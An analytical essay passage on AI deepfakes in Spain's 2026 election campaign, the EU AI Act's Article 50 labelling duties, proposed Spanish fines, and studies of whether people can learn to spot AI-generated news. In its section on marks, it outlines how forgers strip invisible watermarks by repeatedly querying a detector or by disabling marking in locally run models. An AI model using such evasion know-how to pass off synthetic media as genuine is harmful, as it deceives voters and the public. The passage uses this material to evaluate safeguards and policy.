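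A notice at the bottom of the video mentioned AI in tiny, nearly transparent type. Bot Mutiny's *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says the video had nearly 2 million views by 23 October. Óscar López, the digital transformation minister, said people unused to AI could easily mistake the video for reality. The People's Party said it exposed hypocrisy. Leire Díez, a former Socialist whom the video also imitated, began legal action.

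The Socialists complained to the Central Electoral Board, which rejected the complaint about four weeks after the video appeared and ten days before the vote, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026). By then the PP had released a series of videos, according to Sky TG24's *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026). The PP's use of advanced AI to discredit a rival matches what the 2021 paper's marketing quadrant predicts. But late exposure was not the problem, because the party gained its audience openly and journalists knew within days who had made the video and how.

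Older methods were still in use. Maldita.es also debunked an edited video in which the Socialists appeared to play a song called "I will dance on your grave" at a rally in Córdoba.

### Frequent use and proven effect

Spanish parties often made and spread realistic AI videos themselves, according to the Portuguese television report *Campanha eleitoral em Espanha. IA aumenta a desinformação e a manipulação* (RTP, 2026). This suggests that the parties expected the videos to work, or at least to be cheap to make, but it does not show that the videos changed votes.

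Hernandez (2024) writes in *Inteligencia artificial, elecciones, medios y desinformación* that disinformation made with generative AI already affects election results, and points to Slovakia in 2023. Two days before that election, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second, about five percentage points behind the winner. The recording may have cost him support, but nobody knows how many voters changed their minds because of it.

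To measure a fake's effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, ideally choosing at random who sees it. View counts cannot replace this comparison. The nearly 2 million views of the People's Party video include repeat viewings, people abroad, committed supporters and angry opponents. The right won the election, but voters had many reasons for their choice besides the video.

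Some of the Spanish videos could also do harm without changing any votes, by weakening confidence in the count. Erfurth (2026), in *Video sætter nettet i brand efter Spaniens valg*, reported that propaganda continued after the vote and that one AI video was fooling thousands. The videos of shredded ballots accused the Socialists of cheating. The people most likely to believe them had little reason to dispute a victory for the right, so the election did not show how many would have accepted a Socialist win.

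## The countermeasures: labelling, the EU AI Act and media literacy

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues concluded that only a combination of transparency, public education, technology and legislation can counter falsified images. Part of that combination is now compulsory in the European Union, where Article 50 of the EU AI Act has imposed transparency duties for chatbots, AI-generated content and deepfakes since 2 August 2026.

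### The remedies of 2021

The authors use "transparency" mainly to mean honest communication by governments and other institutions. A government that says early and clearly what it knows leaves fewer unanswered questions for forgers to exploit. Gabon's government did the opposite when its president fell ill. The authors doubt that contrary facts persuade people who are emotionally committed to a story, and they recommend exposing the emotional appeal itself. A fact-checker would then show that a video of shredded ballots is fake and also explain how it is designed to make viewers angry. The paper does not test whether this works better than correcting the facts alone.

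The authors mention labels only briefly, repeating a suggestion that platforms mark false content as "altered" when it does not qualify for removal. Platforms would add the label after checking the content, so it could cover a slowed-down video as easily as a deepfake. But it would come late, and only if the platform made the effort. According to Reuters Institute figures cited in the paper, 59% of false items stayed up on Twitter in early 2020, compared with 24% on Facebook.

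The authors expected little from technology alone, because forgers and detectors keep overtaking each other, as attackers and defenders do in cybersecurity. Image recognition programs also make mistakes that people would not. One mistook a turtle for a rifle, and another mistook a cat for guacamole. Forgers can exploit such errors to make pictures that look innocent to people but fool the software. The authors thought digital watermarks would add another layer that forgers would learn to manipulate.

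They discuss an American bill of 2018 that would have scaled the penalties for malicious deepfakes according to the harm and the victim. Critics replied that a law about one technique would soon be outdated, and that existing law already covers the crimes people commit with deepfakes. The authors also foresaw that too few lawyers would understand the subject, that there would be more minor offences than anyone could investigate, and that some forgers would be impossible to identify.

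Their "first and main" defence, discretion with one's own images online, is the weakest of their recommendations. The girls in Almendralejo had only posted ordinary photographs, and a politician cannot avoid cameras. Discretion may reduce the risk for some people, but it makes potential victims responsible for preventing the harm.

Salazar's later statements support these remedies in principle, though a regulator would still have to decide details such as the size of a label. In November 2023 she asked for transparency in generative AI, which is close to what Article 50 now requires. In its release of 5 October 2026, OdiseIA called for supervision and human values "from the design" and listed understanding AI first among its new movement's four lines of action. Her warning to Baena about simulated affection, published on 4 December, supports the case for telling people when they are talking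 to a chatbot.

### What Article 50 requires

The Act divides responsibility between *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and a political party that makes an advertisement with it is a deployer.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless the context makes it obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic content and make it detectable. AESIA, the supervisory agency that Salazar helped to design, lists two exceptions to the marking duty, one for systems that only assist with standard editing and one for systems that do not substantially change the material or its meaning. A program that only brightens a photograph therefore does not have to mark it.

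Under the EU AI Act, deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

The lawyer Cristina Mesa explains the exceptions to these duties in *How to combat deepfakes and other synthetic content (I)*. An obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose its use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in the end credits. Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. This exception makes sense because readers can hold that person to account. It does not cover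 deepfakes, so a deepfake video needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

The exception for satire will be harder to apply, because the People's Party could defend its October video as satire even if the people it imitated called it deception. Someone who sees only a ten-second extract on another platform would also miss any disclosure in the end credits.

The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be breaking other laws but probably not the labelling rule. The same applies to many of the attention seekers in the 2021 paper's diagram.

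Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had a grace period for marking until 2 December. AESIA gives the December date but does not say which systems the grace period covered. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, limited it to systems on the market before 2 August 2026. If the final law kept that limit, providers of generators launched in September had to mark their output from the start. Spain's election campaign fell within the grace period, so parties already had to label their deepfakes, while providers of older generators may not yet have had to mark their output.

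A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detailed instructions on following the law, which is binding. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch (*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

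### How marks work and how they fail

The drafts of the code combined several methods because none is reliable alone. Mesa writes that the second draft required at least metadata and a watermark. Fernando Pérez González, a signal theory professor in the code's working group, describes how both work and how they fail.

Metadata is information stored in the same file as the picture. The provider's software calculates a *hash*, a short number derived from the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. Pérez González points out in *La mula de Napoleón en la era de la IA generativa* that many social networks delete metadata when users upload a picture. Even harmless compression changes the file, so the hash no longer matches.

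A watermark is part of the picture itself. Visible ones, such as the small diamond on images from Google's generator, are easy to crop out. The drafts therefore favoured invisible patterns that only a detector can read and that survive light editing. A forger can still attack them by repeatedly making small changes to the image and running the detector until it no longer finds the mark.

Providers can make this harder by limiting how often anyone may use the detector. But Mesa writes that the second draft also told them to offer free detection tools to journalists, researchers and the public, and wider access to a detector also gives more help to forgers. Providers also prefer to keep their detectors separate and closed, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try several. Pérez González suggests a universal mark that would only indicate which detector to use, though it would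 have to be extremely robust.

Forensic detectors work without providers' cooperation because they look for traces that generators leave by accident. Pérez González says they catch fakes well but flag too many genuine images and cannot explain their decisions. False alarms are a serious problem for a newspaper, because an editor who trusts the detector might discard a real photograph of a crime, and the culprit could then cite the result as evidence that the photograph is fake.

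All of this assumes that the generator adds a mark. Pérez González writes that much depends on whether the big providers, most of them American, agree to follow the code. A forger can also run a public model on a home computer and switch off the marking step, so the 2021 paper was right that determined forgers would get around watermarks. Marks are still useful because most people who post AI images are not determined forgers, and platforms can read the marks and label their images automatically.

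### Labels on the six types of image

Article 50 covers the six types of image in the 2021 paper very unevenly:

| Type of image | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Decontextualised | No | No |
| Partial | No | No |
| Retouched | Usually no, since standard editing is exempt | Usually no |
| Digitally altered | Only if AI made a substantial change | Only if AI made it and it meets the definition of a deepfake |
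| Deepfake | Yes | Yes, in a lighter form for art and satire |
| Generated from nothing | Yes | Only if it resembles existing people, places or events and seems authentic |

Neither the photograph of a Chilean riot that people passed off as Catalan nor the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi would need a label today, because no AI was involved. A synthetic portrait on a fake profile should carry a mark, but it may not need a visible label, since the person does not exist. Most of the cases that Chrysidis and colleagues studied were genuine media with false descriptions, so even perfect compliance would leave most of them unlabelled.

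AESIA has promised the public more than labelling can deliver. In its leaflet *¿Hablamos con una IA?*, the agency tells people that they will know "instantly" whether a photo or video is real, and that all AI-generated or AI-manipulated multimedia content must carry a visible label. But the duty to add a visible label covers deepfakes, not every AI image, and no label can show that a caption is true.

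The promise could even do harm, because someone who believes the law makes every fake carry a label will be more inclined to trust a fake without one. A forger who ignores the law then benefits from everyone else's compliance. The leaflet would be more useful with a note that a label is good evidence of AI, but a missing label is evidence of very little.

Mesa sees a related danger in the liar's dividend, writing that once people are used to looking for AI labels, a dishonest person could use a missing label to deny that something is genuine. It is not obvious why a missing AI label would make a genuine recording look fake. A false watermark seems the greater risk. Mesa notes that someone may have added a watermark later, so a minister's allies could put an AI watermark on a genuine recording of a bribe and circulate that copy.

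One partial defence is a *qualified time stamp*, which cryptographically ties a file to a date and time that EU law presumes to be accurate. Mesa recommends it, though the code does not require it. A time stamp on the original bribe recording would show that the file existed before the marked copy appeared. It could also expose an old riot photograph presented as new, but it cannot show that the scene in front of the camera was real.

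### Spain's proposed fines

Spain's government proposed heavy fines for people and companies that fail to label AI content properly. Dans (2025), in *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, put the maximum at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI, while breaches of Article 50, which covers labelling, carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3%. Dans's figure may therefore be the bill's highest fine rather than the one for unlabelled content. If parliament did not pass the bill before it was dissolved for the November 2026 election, the bill lapsed and would have to start again under a new majority.

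Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University, agreed with the aim but thought that fines would not achieve it. He argued that Spain can hardly fine someone who spreads an election deepfake from a server abroad, and that marks are easy to remove. Large platforms can afford to comply, while small firms face extra costs and uncertainty about what counts as AI-generated. He also found it contradictory to threaten companies with such fines while offering them about 150 million euros in subsidies to adopt AI. He preferred digital education, media literacy, transparent platforms and international cooperation.

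Dans is right about foreign forgers, but many deepfakes, like the People's Party video, have a known maker within reach of the law. A fine could give a party reason to make its AI notice legible. Media literacy lessons would take years and could not oblige the party to do anything.

His objection about small firms is weaker than it looks. The EU labelling duty would bind them even without a Spanish law, and the Act requires member states to set penalties. It also caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros would face at most 60,000 euros for breaching Article 50, which would hurt but is far below 35 million. The uncertainty about what to label is a stronger objection, and the code can only partly resolve it.

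### Can people learn to tell?

In their 2021 paper, Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues agree with Dans on the value of education. They reasoned that if nobody can stop the forgers, the next best thing is to make the audience harder to fool. Their evidence was thin. They cited the 2018 Media Literacy Index for a correlation between education, critical judgement and press freedom. But the compilers combined existing figures, including school results and press freedom ratings, without testing anyone's judgement, so the index could not show that education protects people from false news.

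A more direct test suggests that studying communication is not enough. In February and March 2024, García-Marín, Suárez-Álvarez and García-Jiménez (2025), in *Everything is believable*, gave six short news texts to 245 communication students at Rey Juan Carlos University. Two were true stories from news agencies. ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other four from invented headlines, and the researchers had lightly edited two of these, adding made-up source names and replacing vague words. The students, who did not know that any of the stories were false, rated each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, precision and clarity. The researchers averaged these three ratings to give each story a credibility score.

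| Type of story | Truthfulness | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| False, written by ChatGPT and edited | 3.54 | 3.65 |
| True | 3.47 | 3.50 |
| False, written by ChatGPT and unedited | 3.35 | 3.43 |

The scores are very close, and journalism students did no better than the others. The result is less conclusive than the researchers suggest. False news beat true news on every measure only among the edited stories, but their summary makes the claim without that limit. The study defined precision as good writing, so two thirds of the credibility score measures whether a text is well written and easy to understand, which ChatGPT's texts usually are. With only two stories of each type, the choice of topics could also have affected the ranking.

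The researchers support their claim that the students saw no difference by showing that students who gave high marks to true stories also tended to give high marks to false ones. This correlation does not rule out a difference between the averages. Still, a group that could easily recognise false news would have produced a much larger gap, and newer models write better than ChatGPT 3.5.

An AI label might have changed the scores, though not necessarily for the better. García-Marín and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken, who found that readers rated news more highly when told that a human had written it. A label could therefore lower trust in an accurate AI-written report as well as a false one, and give publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

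The most important limit of the experiment is that a researcher watched the students to make sure they did not look anything up. It therefore measured only whether they could recognise a false story from the text alone. Media literacy also includes looking things up. A reader who searches for an invented source and finds no trace of the person has learned something that the text could not reveal.

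The same applies to pictures. Teachers can train people to look for hands with six fingers or earrings that blend into the earlobe, but Pérez González writes that such flaws are disappearing very quickly. Students who learned the old signs may even trust a new fake because its hands look right. A close look would not help with the Chilean riot either, since there is nothing wrong with the photograph. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, could show where it came from. A wholly generated image has no original to find, so people have to ask who published it first and whether anyone reliable confirms the event.

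Trials suggest that people can learn to check sources. Sam Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six lessons that taught American high school students to leave an unfamiliar website and see what others say about it. Students who took the lessons improved more than those in ordinary classes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that a short list of tips helped Americans distinguish false headlines from mainstream news, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Neither study tested today's AI images.

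In Spain, Pedroche-Santoveña and Feliz-Murias have described the first design phase of Pincha La Burbuja, a platform for older school pupils and university students built around a conversational AI. It draws on *inoculation theory*, the idea that people resist manipulation better after seeing a weakened example of it. A useful trial of the platform would let students search the web, include genuine photographs with false captions, and retest the students months later. It would also measure whether they still believed true stories, because a student who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the fakes.

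Even good training depends on people wanting to know the truth. Magallón argues that it now matters less whether shared material is false than how well it supports a narrative. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture of a hated politician in handcuffs may know it is fake, and neither a label nor a lesson in checking sources would give them a reason to stop.
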